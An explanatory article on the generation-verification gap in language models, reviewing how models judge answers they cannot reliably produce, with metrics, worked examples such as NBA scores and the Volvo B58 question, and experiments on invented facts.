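# Eliciting what pretrained language models can judge but not reliably answer

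## What does it mean for a model to judge an answer it cannot produce?

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. People mostly use these models to answer questions, but a model can also be given a question with an answer and asked whether the answer is correct. Models are often better at judging answers than at producing them. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap, and some have tried to use it by training models on their own judgements, without human labels.

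Old basketball scores show the gap plainly. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 for the final scores of past games in the NBA, the American professional league. For games from around 2013 it gave the right score about half the time. When they showed it the right score and asked whether that was correct, it accepted the score 80% of the time, and when they showed it an altered score it rejected that 88% of the time. Every game got one question of each kind, so the averages can be combined. Even if the failures fall as awkwardly as they possibly could, there must be some 18% of games on which GPT 5.4 failed to give the right score and yet accepted the right one and rejected the wrong one. (Each average carries a margin of five to seven points, so the 18% is rough.)

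The percentages are not directly comparable, because guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right but almost no basketball scores. A fair comparison has to correct for chance.

### How a model answers and how it judges

GPT 5.4 is a finished assistant, but most work on training without labels starts from a pretrained model, also called a base model. This is the result of the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a huge collection of text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant using demonstrations, human preferences or rewards. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), whose experiments are discussed repeatedly below, counts a model as pretrained only if it has had no post-training.

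A base model continues text, and an answer to a question is one kind of continuation. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, gives an example. After the words "The capital of France is", a base model from Meta's Llama family continues with "Paris". With a stray space after "is", it continues with "1300KM from Spain", even though the model still contains the fact about Paris. Llama's tokens normally carry the space at the front of the next word, so in the training text a loose space at the end of a phrase mostly came before a number.

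To generate a longer answer, the software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer *a* to a question *q* is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

The software may choose the most likely token at every step (greedy decoding) or draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities (sampling). Either way, a correct answer that starts with an unlikely token will rarely, if ever, appear. If its first token has a probability of one in a thousand, the answer will appear in at most about one sample in a thousand, even if every later token is almost certain.

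A model can judge an answer without writing anything. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) describe the usual method in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Their prompt gives the question and a proposed answer, offers the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and ends with "The proposed answer is:". The experimenter then reads off P(True), the probability the model gives to the "True" option as the next token. Other words always get some probability too, so Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), who used "Yes" and "No" in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, divided P(Yes) by the sum of P(Yes) and P(No). For example, if "Yes" gets 0.3 and "No" gets 0.1, the score is 0.75.

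In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) report one question in enough detail to compare a model's probability of generating an answer with its P(True) for that answer. They asked the post-trained version of Google's Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The reference answer is "Volvo Buses", but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. "Volvo Buses" had a probability close to zero and did not appear in 1,000 samples, but its P(True) was 0.98.

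A high P(True) for a correct answer means little without the scores of the wrong answers, and some of those were high too. "BMW Group" also got 0.98, and "BMW" got 0.94. Only "BMW engines", at 0.245, and the carmaker Stellantis, near zero, scored low. Judging still beat generating here. Of the eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer, P(True) ranked the right one higher in five, while the probability of generating the answer did so in three.

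### Judging when simply asked, and judging once the task is clear

In zero-shot prompting, the model gets the question with no worked examples. In few-shot prompting, several worked examples come before the question, and with a hundred or more it is called many-shot prompting. The choice is often minor for an assistant but matters a great deal for a base model, because only the prompt indicates what sort of text the base model is continuing.

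Kadavath and colleagues saw this when they had base models judge answers that the models had sampled themselves. Zero-shot, P(True) was near 50% for a typical answer. With worked examples it became reasonably well calibrated, meaning that roughly 80% of the answers rated at 80% were correct. More examples mainly improved calibration and did less to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. So even scores clustered around 50% can rank correct answers above incorrect ones fairly well.

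Wen and colleagues found that zero-shot accuracy was often no better than chance on three datasets of true-or-false judgements, even with a prompt that Anthropic had tuned to make base models behave like assistants. Shrivastava and colleagues then tested the same datasets with a few worked examples in the prompt, labelled "True" or "False" at random. Four such examples raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points on school mathematics and about 13 on common misconceptions. On the third dataset, which compares pairs of replies, accuracy with a single randomly labelled example was within a percentage point of few-shot prompting with correct labels. Overall, they report that random labels closed 53–93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and many-shot prompting with correct labels.

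Random labels carry no information about which answers are right, so the examples must have helped in some other way, presumably by showing the format, the kind of question, and that a verdict is due at the end. Correct labels still help in some cases. In mathematics, accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels but reached about 68% with sixteen correctly labelled examples. Some of the poor zero-shot performance may be due to a typing error, since the prompts in Wen and colleagues' experiments seem to have ended in the same stray space that disrupted the capital-of-France example. When Shrivastava and colleagues removed it, zero-shot accuracy improved a little and accuracy with random examples improved more.

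"The model can judge this" may therefore mean that the model judges well when simply asked, or that it judges well once a prompt or a little training has made the task clear. Much of the later evidence supports only the second reading, which concerns what a researcher can get out of a model. A user who types in a bare question may not see this ability.

### Eliciting an ability and teaching one

The other way to make a task clear is fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. Unlike a prompt, fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, the numbers it computes with. The standard reference point is fine-tuning on golden labels, the correct labels that come with a benchmark. If a base model judges at chance before fine-tuning on golden labels and judges well afterward, it may have learned the ability from the training, or it may have had it all along.

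*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes eliciting an ability from teaching it. Training elicits an ability when it brings out structure that the model already had but did not readily show, and teaches one when it has to add structure that the model lacked. Some cases are clearly teaching. For example, no prompt could elicit from an ordinary model the fact that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari, because both names were invented for experiments by Davidson and colleagues, who had to train the fact in. Usually it is harder to tell, since a hidden ability and an absent one can produce identical zero-shot scores.

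Donoway and colleagues propose to tell them apart by how much information the training has to supply. A label to which the model gave even odds costs one bit, and a label to which it gave a probability of 0.9 costs only about 0.15 bits. Their measure, excess description length, adds up what each training label cost at the moment the model first met it, and subtracts what the same number of new labels would cost the finished model:

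EDL = Σᵢ [ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, before training on example i) − average cost per label after training ]

A model that moves from even odds to a probability of 0.9 after five labels has absorbed about four bits. One that stays at even odds for five thousand labels before making the same move has absorbed about four thousand bits, and it is much more natural to say that it was taught. *Bits That Count* reports experiments with this measure in which elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to a comparable level, in many cases a few bits from one example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts trained parameters instead. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. So few parameters seem more likely to activate an existing skill than to store a new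 one.

Plain factual errors raise the same doubt. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model that does not answer "Oasis" may never have stored the fact, or may have stored it in a form that this question does not reach. Whether a model can recall a fact can depend on the direction of the question alone. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given those parents, could name the child only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him when asked for her son. Llama base models showed the same asymmetry, so post-training cannot be the whole explanation.

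### The three datasets

Wen and colleagues recast three benchmarks as true-or-false judgements, and much of the later work has continued to use them. Each item gives a claim and ends with "I think this Claim is", and the model's next word is its verdict.

TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, with several candidate answers to each question. The model judges each candidate. For example, one question is which cities get less rainfall than Boston, and one candidate answer is that San Francisco and Los Angeles do.

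GSM8K is a benchmark of school math word problems that a model has to solve. In the recast version, the model is given a solution written by a language model and has to judge whether it is correct. In one problem, a boy called Arnel has ten boxes of pencils. The proposed solution calculates that he shared 5 × 8 = 40 pencils with friends, so he had 50 in all, or 5 in each box. The golden label depends on the reasoning as well as the final number, and Wen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check the steps against the benchmark's own solution.

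Alpaca contains requests to an assistant, each with two replies. In one example, the user asks for a medium-level sudoku puzzle. In Reply A, the assistant says the puzzle is attached, and in Reply B it starts to explain the nine-by-nine grid. The claim is that A is more helpful and harmless than B. No fact settles this, so the golden label in the test set is the majority vote of four people. Accuracy on Alpaca therefore measures agreement with a small panel.

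### Where the idea comes from, and why it matters

Psychologists have long studied a similar contrast in people, between recalling a name and recognizing it in a list. Davidson and colleagues cite theories that recall and recognition rely on related but partly separate mechanisms. Gekhman and colleagues compare their results to the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person cannot retrieve a word they know. I would not rely heavily on the analogy with human memory, because a language model runs the same next-token computation whether it is answering or judging.

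The term "generator-discriminator gap" is more recent. Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used it in 2022 and credited Alex Gray with coining it. They had trained models to summarise what a text says on a given topic and to say whether a summary has flaws. To measure the gap, they had a model write two summaries, kept the one it judged better, and compared that with an average summary. The chosen summary was better on the whole, and the same held on their synthetic tasks, except where a model could not do the task at all. These models had learned both jobs from human demonstrations and labels, so the original finding was not about base models. Saunders and colleagues also expected the size of the gap to depend on the problem. There might be no gap for computing a hash, a fixed scrambling of some data, but a large one for recovering the data from the hash.

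Saunders and colleagues cared about this because developers train assistants on human demonstrations and ratings, which depend on people being able to do the task or at least recognise when a model has done it well. They imagine a common software security flaw that no human has discovered yet. People would label code containing the flaw as safe, so training a model on those labels would not teach it to avoid the flaw.

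Milder versions of the problem already exist. Wen and colleagues showed five people pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which the man had written. The people were right on 60% of the test pairs, while a pretrained model prompted with golden labels was right on 80%. The golden labels were available because the bloggers had stated their gender. On a task like this where nobody had the answers, human labels would be the only ones available, and 40% of them would be wrong. Wen and colleagues' method, Internal Coherence Maximization, instead takes labels from the model's own judgements, which can help only if those judgements are better than people's.

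## How can judging and producing be compared fairly?

Suppose a language model answers 30% of questions correctly and judges proposed answers with 70% accuracy. These figures don't show that it judges better than it answers, because guessing alone scores 50% on a balanced true-or-false test but close to zero on open questions. The comparison is also unfair if the model judges its own answers. Since 70% of those are wrong, labeling every answer wrong would score 70%.

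Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of the better constant verdict. If α is the share of wrong answers among those the model judges, their verification score and its corrected version are

U_V = (1 − α) × P(accept a right answer) + α × P(reject a wrong answer)

U′_V = U_V − max(α, 1 − α)

The judge that always says "wrong" now gets 0.7 − 0.7 = 0, as it should.

The corrected score, U′_V, cannot be compared directly with accuracy at answering, because the two have different maximums. In the basketball example, with α at 0.5, U′_V cannot exceed 0.5, while accuracy can reach 1. GPT 5.4 accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of altered ones, which gives a U_V of 0.84 and a U′_V of 0.34. When asked for the score directly, it was right half the time, so subtracting one result from the other would misleadingly suggest that it judges worse than it answers. Dividing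 0.34 by the maximum of 0.5 (a step that Davidson and colleagues do not take) gives 0.68, which matches the minimum overlap in the previous section and is 0.18 above the score for answering.

The score also depends on how often users are right. If they were right nine times out of ten, GPT 5.4 would score 0.81 with the same rates of accepting and rejecting, and always saying "right" would score 0.90.

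For a model that judges its own answers, Davidson and colleagues set α to the model's error rate and subtract its accuracy at answering from its accuracy at judging. They don't correct for judges that always give the same verdict, so the judge that always outputs "wrong" scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 higher than the generator that is right 30% of the time. A positive difference is therefore not evidence that a model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

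### What the verdicts are worth as a filter

A more practical approach is to discard the answers that the judge rejects and check whether the rest are more accurate. If the generator is right 30% of the time, and the judge accepts 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, then out of 100 answers the judge accepts 21 of the 30 right ones and 21 of the 70 wrong ones. Half of the accepted answers are right, so filtering raises accuracy from 30% to 50%. A perfect judge would raise it by 70 points, so the 20-point gain is about 0.29 of the maximum.

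This judge gave correct verdicts on 21 + 49 = 70 answers, as many as a judge that always says "wrong". Its corrected verification score is therefore zero, even though it is a useful filter and the constant judge, which accepts nothing, is not.

If *p* is the generator's accuracy, *t* the share of right answers that the judge accepts and *s* the share of wrong answers that it accepts, the gain is

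gain = p(1 − p)(t − s) / (p·t + (1 − p)·s)

So the filter helps whenever the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, however poor its overall accuracy.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, made this gain their definition of the generation-verification gap. A judge *g* scores each answer from a generator *f*, which may be the same model, and a rule turns the scores into weights. The simplest rule gives weight 1 to answers above a threshold and 0 to the rest. With J for average accuracy, the definition is

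gap(f, g) = J(f after weighting by g) − J(f)

The weighting is done separately for each question. The 20-point gap above is therefore calculated for a generator that has a 30% chance of being right on every question. Suppose instead that the generator always gets the same 30 questions right and the other 70 wrong. Half of the accepted answers would still be right, but only because the filter had dropped more answers to the hard questions. No question would have a better answer than before, so the gap would be zero.

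Song and colleagues point out that the gap also has a ceiling. A generator that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, and its few mistakes are probably subtle. They therefore define a relative gap as well, which divides each question's gain by the room for improvement on that question:

relative gap = average over questions of (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

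This measure can give a lot of weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right. If filtering lowers accuracy on one question from 95% to 90%, that question counts as −1, which cancels the +1 from a perfect filter on another question. The two gaps can also differ in sign. For Qwen-1.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, one of the filters that Song and colleagues tried on the GSM8K math problems raised accuracy by 0.7 points but had a slightly negative relative gap.

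The relative gap also doesn't isolate the quality of the judge. If the judge still accepts 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones while only the generator improves, the relative gap rises from 0.29 at 30% accuracy to 0.40 at 50% and 0.55 at 90%. The absolute gap is 20 points at both 30% and 50% accuracy, then falls to 5.5 points at 90%. If larger models have larger relative gaps, part of the increase may therefore reflect better answers rather than better judging.

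A reported gap also depends on the threshold for keeping a solution, not just on the model. Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 14B score its own GSM8K solutions by the probability of the word "Correct". Keeping solutions that scored at least 0.7 raised accuracy by 2.4 points. With a threshold of 0.8, accuracy fell by 1.1 points, and with a threshold at the 80th percentile of each question's scores, it fell by 5.6. Song and colleagues used the thresholds that worked best, which is reasonable for studying the gap, but someone without correct labels could not have chosen them that way.

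Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, avoid thresholds by making the model choose. It writes several answers to a question, then sees them together and picks the best. Their measure is

DG-DIFF = S_disc − S_gen

where S_disc is the average score of the chosen answer and S_gen that of an answer drawn at random from the same set. Both use the benchmark's usual metric. Because the candidates are the same, the two scores have the same highest and lowest possible values, and choosing blindly gives a difference of zero on average.

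Our example judge does a little worse on this measure. Suppose it sees four independent attempts at each question and picks at random among those it accepts, or among all four if it accepts none. It would choose a right answer about 46% of the time, a difference of 16 points instead of 20. Even a perfect judge could reach only 76%, because all four attempts are wrong 24% of the time.

If the attempts are all alike, the difference is zero however good the judge is, so a result near zero can mean either that the model judges badly or that the attempts differed little. Jiang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which favours the more probable tokens and so makes repeated answers more likely. The model also has to state its choice in a readable form. When it didn't, Jiang and colleagues gave it the score of the worst candidate, though they say this usually happened less than 5% of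 the time.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Filtering and choosing measure what a judge adds to a generator. Gekhman and colleagues instead put generating and judging on a single scale. They take any method that gives each candidate answer a number S, and count how often a right answer gets a higher number than a wrong answer to the same question:

K = (pairs in which S(right) > S(wrong)) / (number of right answers × number of wrong answers)

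S can be the probability of generating the answer, P(True), or the output of a probe, a small classifier that they trained to read correctness from the model's internal activations. Random numbers give a K of about 0.5 in every case, so the problem of unequal guessing odds disappears. (The full definition also averages over different wordings of the question, but their experiments used one wording each.)

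For example, the question about the Volvo B58 bus has two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs.

| Candidate answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
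| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

The model is more likely to generate "Volvo" than any wrong answer except "BMW", which gives three correctly ordered pairs. "Volvo Buses" is the least likely of the six answers, so it adds none. P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and ties it with "BMW Group", and a tie counts as a miss. It ranks "Volvo" above two wrong answers, for a total of five correctly ordered pairs. The probe ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones.

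The generation column favours short answers, so Gekhman and colleagues also tried a version that averages over answer length. Here it made the result worse, moving "BMW Group" just ahead of "Volvo" (0.114 to 0.110) and lowering K to 2/8.

K depends only on how the scores rank the answers, not on how high the scores are. The probe has a perfect K, but its highest score is 0.465, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject all six answers. With the same threshold, P(True) would accept both right answers along with "BMW Group" and "BMW", which makes it the better yes-or-no judge on this question despite its lower K. To turn scores into true-or-false labels, a researcher needs a good threshold as well as a good ranking.

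A high K does not guarantee that the top-ranked answer is right either. If there are one right answer and nine wrong ones, and the right answer ranks second, K is 8/9 but the top answer is wrong. Gekhman and colleagues use a stricter measure, K*, for this. It is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise, so a single mislabelled candidate can flip it.

K resembles the area under the ROC curve, a common classifier score equal to the chance that a random right example outranks a random wrong one. But researchers usually calculate that area over all questions at once. When the candidates are the model's own answers, a judge could then do well just by giving high scores to every answer to an easy question. This would not raise K, because K compares only answers to the same question.

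Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, use a ranking for a different purpose: to measure whether the generator and the judge (which they call the validator) agree. Earlier work had mostly checked whether a model accepts the answers it generates. They object that this ignores less likely answers, which a model also has to assess when it judges other people's text. Their measure uses log-odds:

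generator: l_G = log( p / (1 − p) ), where p is the probability of the answer's first token

validator: l_V = log( P(yes) / P(no) )

They calculate the Pearson correlation ρ between l_G and l_V across all question-answer pairs in a dataset. A value of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and a low value means a large gap.

For example, the small model Gemma 2 2B answers yes when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but it assigns a low probability to "mammal" as the continuation of "A poodle is a kind of". It answers no when asked whether olives are fruit, even though "fruit" is its most likely next word after "Olives are a kind of".

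The correlation between the two scores can be high just because both separate right answers from wrong ones. On questions about categories like these, Gemma's overall correlation was 76, where 100 is perfect, but it was only 55 among the right answers and 45 among the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore report all three correlations.

The paper is named after its proposed method for closing the gap. The method takes two question-answer pairs and trains the model to give "Yes" a higher probability for the pair whose answer it was more likely to generate. The correlation rose by 31.8 points on average, and Gemma's rose from 76 to 94 on the category questions.

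Training can increase agreement without improving correctness, though. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the training raised Gemma's correlation among right answers from 19 to 57. But the share of right answers Gemma accepted fell from 64% to 40%, and a measure of how highly the generator ranked the right answer fell from 53 to 10. The two Llama models tested on TriviaQA showed little loss in generation.

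A perfect correlation may not even be desirable. A poodle is both a dog and a mammal, and a judge can give both labels a probability near 1. A generator has to divide its probability between them, so a low probability for "mammal" need not be a mistake. RankAlign also trains the validator to follow the generator, which could remove the advantage in judging that training without human labels tries to use. Rodriguez and colleagues also tried training the generator to follow the validator, but this raised the correlation less.

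### Which answers the judge sees

Two choices can matter more than the formula: where the candidate answers come from, and how hard the wrong ones are to reject.

The Volvo question shows how the source of the answers affects the comparison. The model never wrote "Volvo Buses", so Gekhman and colleagues added it by hand, as they did with the reference answer for 64% of their questions on average. Without "Volvo Buses", "Volvo" is the only right answer and there are four pairs. The probability of generating the answer gets three of them right, and P(True) gets two. On this question, judging beats generating only when the reference answer is included.

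Neither version is wrong. Adding an answer that the model almost never produces will tend to lower the generator's K, but it fairly tests whether the model can recognise such an answer. Jiang and colleagues left these answers out because they wanted to know whether a model can improve by judging its own work, and recognising a correct answer doesn't help with that if it is not among the model's attempts. Training on a model's own labels can use either the model's answers or ones added from outside. The three datasets described earlier supply the claims, so they depend on how well the model judges text it did not write.

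Davidson and colleagues note that, when asked for the capital of France, a model can reject the wrong answer "Banana" far more easily than "London". Similarly, if "Volvo" and "BMW engines" were the only candidate answers to the Volvo question, generation probability, P(True) and the probe would all have a K of 1, and the comparison would show no gap.

Jiang and colleagues tested the effect. On TriviaQA, they replaced the model's wrong answers with correct answers to other questions, so a question about a person might include a place among its options. On GSM8K, they multiplied or divided the wrong numbers by 100. DG-DIFF improved on both datasets even though the models were unchanged, and on TriviaQA choosing beat generating by a wide margin. A test with carelessly chosen wrong answers can therefore show a large gap even if the model cannot pick out its own mistakes.

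One reason to sample wrong answers from the model itself is to make them harder to reject. Gekhman and colleagues note that a question about whom someone married has some eight billion possible answers. Most names drawn at random would be too easy to rule out, whereas the model's own wrong answers are at least probable enough for it to generate them.

The drawback is that a better generator's answers are also harder to judge. To separate the effects of the generator and the judge, Song and colleagues had models of different sizes judge each other's answers. The gap grew as the judge became larger with the generator fixed, and shrank as the generator became larger with the judge fixed. They attribute the shrinking to larger generators making errors that are harder to detect.

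## Why might judging be easier than producing?

A model uses the same parameters to answer questions and to judge answers. If GPT 5.4 can recognise the right score of a basketball game, it could in principle find that score by going through the possible scores and giving the one it accepts. So it is not obvious why judging should be easier than answering.

A judge can be right most of the time about a single score and still be of little use for finding the correct one, because there are so many wrong scores to reject. Davidson and colleagues raised or lowered the scores by one to ten points. If both teams' points can change, each game has 20 × 20 = 400 such wrong scores. For games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 accepted 12% of the altered scores. At that rate, a search through all 400 would produce 48 wrong scores, usually along with the right one.

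### Three kinds of gap

Davidson and colleagues argue that researchers have used one name for at least three different things.

A factual gap is a difference between recalling a fact and recognising it. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the form of the two tasks widens this gap. A verdict is usually a choice between two words, while an answer is a sequence of tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 or more, and errors compound. For example, if each of five tokens has a 90% chance of being right, the whole answer is right only 59% of the time.

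A computational gap arises when a solution is easier to check than to find, as with a sudoku. An aesthetic gap arises when taste exceeds skill. For example, people can recognise the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose without being able to write like him, and language models sometimes prefer a stronger model's output to their own without being able to match it.

The three datasets Wen and colleagues used roughly match the three classes. TruthfulQA is about facts, GSM8K is about calculation, and Alpaca is about which reply is better. A single explanation is unlikely to cover all three.

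The aesthetic gap has the least theory behind it, and the theory of the computational gap doesn't carry over. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) proves, in an idealised setting, that a perfect checker of mathematical truth gives no information about which true statements are worth making. It would accept both 2 + 2 = 4 and a famous theorem. People also disagree about quality, and *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states that no judge with fixed verdicts can be perfectly accurate on a task where people disagree. If three people in four prefer Reply A, the best fixed verdict is Reply A, which still disagrees with the fourth person.

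### One verdict against many possible answers

The argument from compounding errors has two weaknesses. First, later tokens often follow almost automatically from earlier ones, as "Francisco" does from "San", so a long answer is not necessarily much harder than a short one. Second, judging can also involve generating a long sequence. In Davidson and colleagues' own tests of invented facts, described below, the models wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

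In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that producing is harder than judging because a generator has to avoid every wrong answer, so it implicitly has to decide whether each possible answer is valid. Their explanation doesn't depend on models writing one token at a time, which they consider no more significant than the fact that people speak one word at a time.

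To make this precise, they turn a base model into a judge. The judge sees an even mixture of valid texts and randomly chosen errors, and it calls a text valid if the model's probability of generating it is above a threshold, 1 divided by the number of possible errors. They then prove that

generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − (valid texts / possible errors) − δ

where δ measures miscalibration, which they argue is small after pretraining.

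Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. Each date's probability is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge calls them all invalid and is wrong half the time. The bound then puts the generation error at 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is how often a random guess at a birthday is wrong.

In this example the judge's 50% is no better than the generator's 0.3%, since neither has any idea of the date. The factor of two is the same correction for chance as in the previous section. Rearranged, and leaving out the small terms, the bound becomes

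generation accuracy ≤ 2 × judging accuracy − 1

The right-hand side is the judging accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. The result therefore allows judging to be better than generating even after adjusting for guessing, but it doesn't show that there is a difference or how large it would be. The result also depends on there being many possible errors. If there is only one right answer and one wrong one, the correction term is 1 and the bound is trivial.

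A more serious limitation is that the judge in Kalai and colleagues' proof uses the probability that the model generates a text, whereas P(True) comes from asking the model a question about the text. The proof shows that a good generator's probabilities can be used to judge texts well, but it doesn't imply that the model will give good verdicts when asked.

### Learning and forgetting invented facts

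Real facts make it hard to study whether models learn to judge a fact before they can state it, because nobody outside the developers can tell how often a given fact appeared in training. Davidson and colleagues therefore invented 150 facts, 25 each about politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. For each fact they had ten paraphrased sentences, such as "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali."

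They trained eight models on these sentences, a small one (3 to 4 billion parameters) and a larger one (11 to 14 billion) from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families. The training data contained no questions. After each pass through the data, they asked the models for the answers and had them judge proposed answers. They asked the judging question both as "is the answer correct?" and as "is the answer incorrect?" to catch models that tend to agree with whatever they are asked.

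In every family and at both sizes, models learned to judge answers before they learned to produce them. For a while, they could judge well above chance but produce almost none of the answers, so different guessing odds don't fully explain the gap. More training usually closed it, though Phi-4 Mini (3.8 billion parameters) still had a gap at the end. The training loss, the usual measure of progress, could fall steadily throughout without showing when the gap opened or closed.

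Judging also lasted longer when Davidson and colleagues went on to train the models on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences from Wikipedia. The models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined gradually and then levelled off. It levelled off higher in larger models and in models that had trained longer on the invented facts beforehand.

In a third experiment, they rewrote the sentences so that each fact had a new answer, and trained the models on those. The models began giving the new answer, but when asked to judge, they accepted both the new answer and the old one, which Davidson and colleagues call a "multi-verse" state. Nothing in the new sentences stated that the old answer was wrong. For some facts, accepting both may not be a mistake, since a disease can have two cures.

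The wrong candidates in these tests were rather easy to reject. To test whether a model would reject a false statement, Davidson and colleagues paired an invented name with a real one, for example by asking whether Hoibalbali cures malaria, because a question about two unrelated invented names has no clear right answer. But a model could pass this test by learning only that "Hoibalbali" and "Blue Striped Axzazari" go together, without learning that one cures the other. Such an association might well form before the model can produce the name, and training on new sentences probably wouldn't erase it. The experiments may therefore show only that familiarity with a pair of names comes early and lasts, not that knowledge of how they are related does.

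The models were also finished assistants, not base models. Davidson and colleagues chose them because they wanted models that could follow instructions and answer questions reliably. They added the facts after pretraining, in short sentences that each stated the whole fact, whereas ordinary pretraining data often buries a fact in other text. They expect the effects to be at least as strong with natural data, but did not test this in pretraining.

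### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues tested whether the same pattern occurs in much larger models by comparing facts that probably differ in how often people write about them. They asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models for closing values of the S&P 500 share index, NBA scores, and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery, all from 2002 to 2024. The share index gets the most coverage and the lottery the least. For the judging questions, they changed the index by up to 2%, the NBA scores by up to ten points, and two of the five main lottery numbers by up to twenty.

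They describe three regimes. With very little data, a model can neither state a fact nor judge it. With more, it can judge the fact but not state it. With enough, it can do both. Older events tended to fall in the first two regimes and newer ones in the third, and the change came earliest for the share index. The lottery numbers did not fully reach the third regime in any year. These results also suggest that length is not the main obstacle, because the share index changed earliest even though a closing value such as 1,234.56 has more digits than a basketball score.

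The overall averages look different once corrected for chance. The table gives the results at low reasoning effort, averaged over the three datasets. The last column uses the same rescaling as above, which Davidson and colleagues do not apply.

| Model | Right answers | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
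| GPT 5.4 nano | 0.00 | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.34 |

Without the correction, every model seems to judge better than it answers, and the smallest models have the widest gaps in their families. GPT 5.4 nano has the widest gap overall, at 0.39, although its verdicts are less accurate than random guessing. With the correction, the gap almost disappears. If a model recognises a share *k* of the facts and guesses about the rest, its rescaled score is *k*. So apart from nano, these averages are about what we would expect if the models recognise roughly as many facts as they can state.

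This doesn't rule out a gap in the middle regime, like the one described for basketball games from around 2013. The altered values were also close to the true ones, which makes judging harder. On the other hand, some models declined to answer questions, especially about the lottery, but none declined to judge, so part of the apparent gap reflects caution about answering rather than missing knowledge.

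Davidson and colleagues also raised the reasoning effort from low to medium, which gives a model more room to think of candidates and check them before it answers. If models could easily turn recognition into recall, this should have helped, but GPT 5.4 still gave the right answer 45% of the time. It accepted more of the right statements (90%, up from 82%) but rejected slightly fewer of the altered ones (61%, down from 64%). This fits the search through 400 basketball scores, in which the accepted wrong answers far outnumber the right one.

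Davidson and colleagues tested how models handle changing facts using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of American songs. They asked whether a song had held a certain rank in a certain week, when it had held that rank a few weeks earlier or later. For both GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, the odds of rejecting these songs were roughly 40% lower than for other songs from the top ten. Old facts that persist after an update would explain wrongly accepting songs that had held the rank earlier. GPT 5.4 did make more errors of this kind, but Gemini 3 Flash erred about as often on songs that held the rank later, which looks more like confusion between nearby dates.

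### Solutions that are easier to check than to find

The explanation for computational gaps comes from complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. A problem is in the class P if it can be solved in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, and in NP if a proposed solution can be checked that quickly.

A standard example is the Hamiltonian cycle. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and the task is to find a route along the lines that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a route through 10 points only requires confirming that its 10 lines exist, but finding one may mean considering up to 181,440 routes, or about 6 × 10¹⁶ for 20 points. Clever algorithms do better than trying every route, but none is known to run in a manageable time on every large graph.

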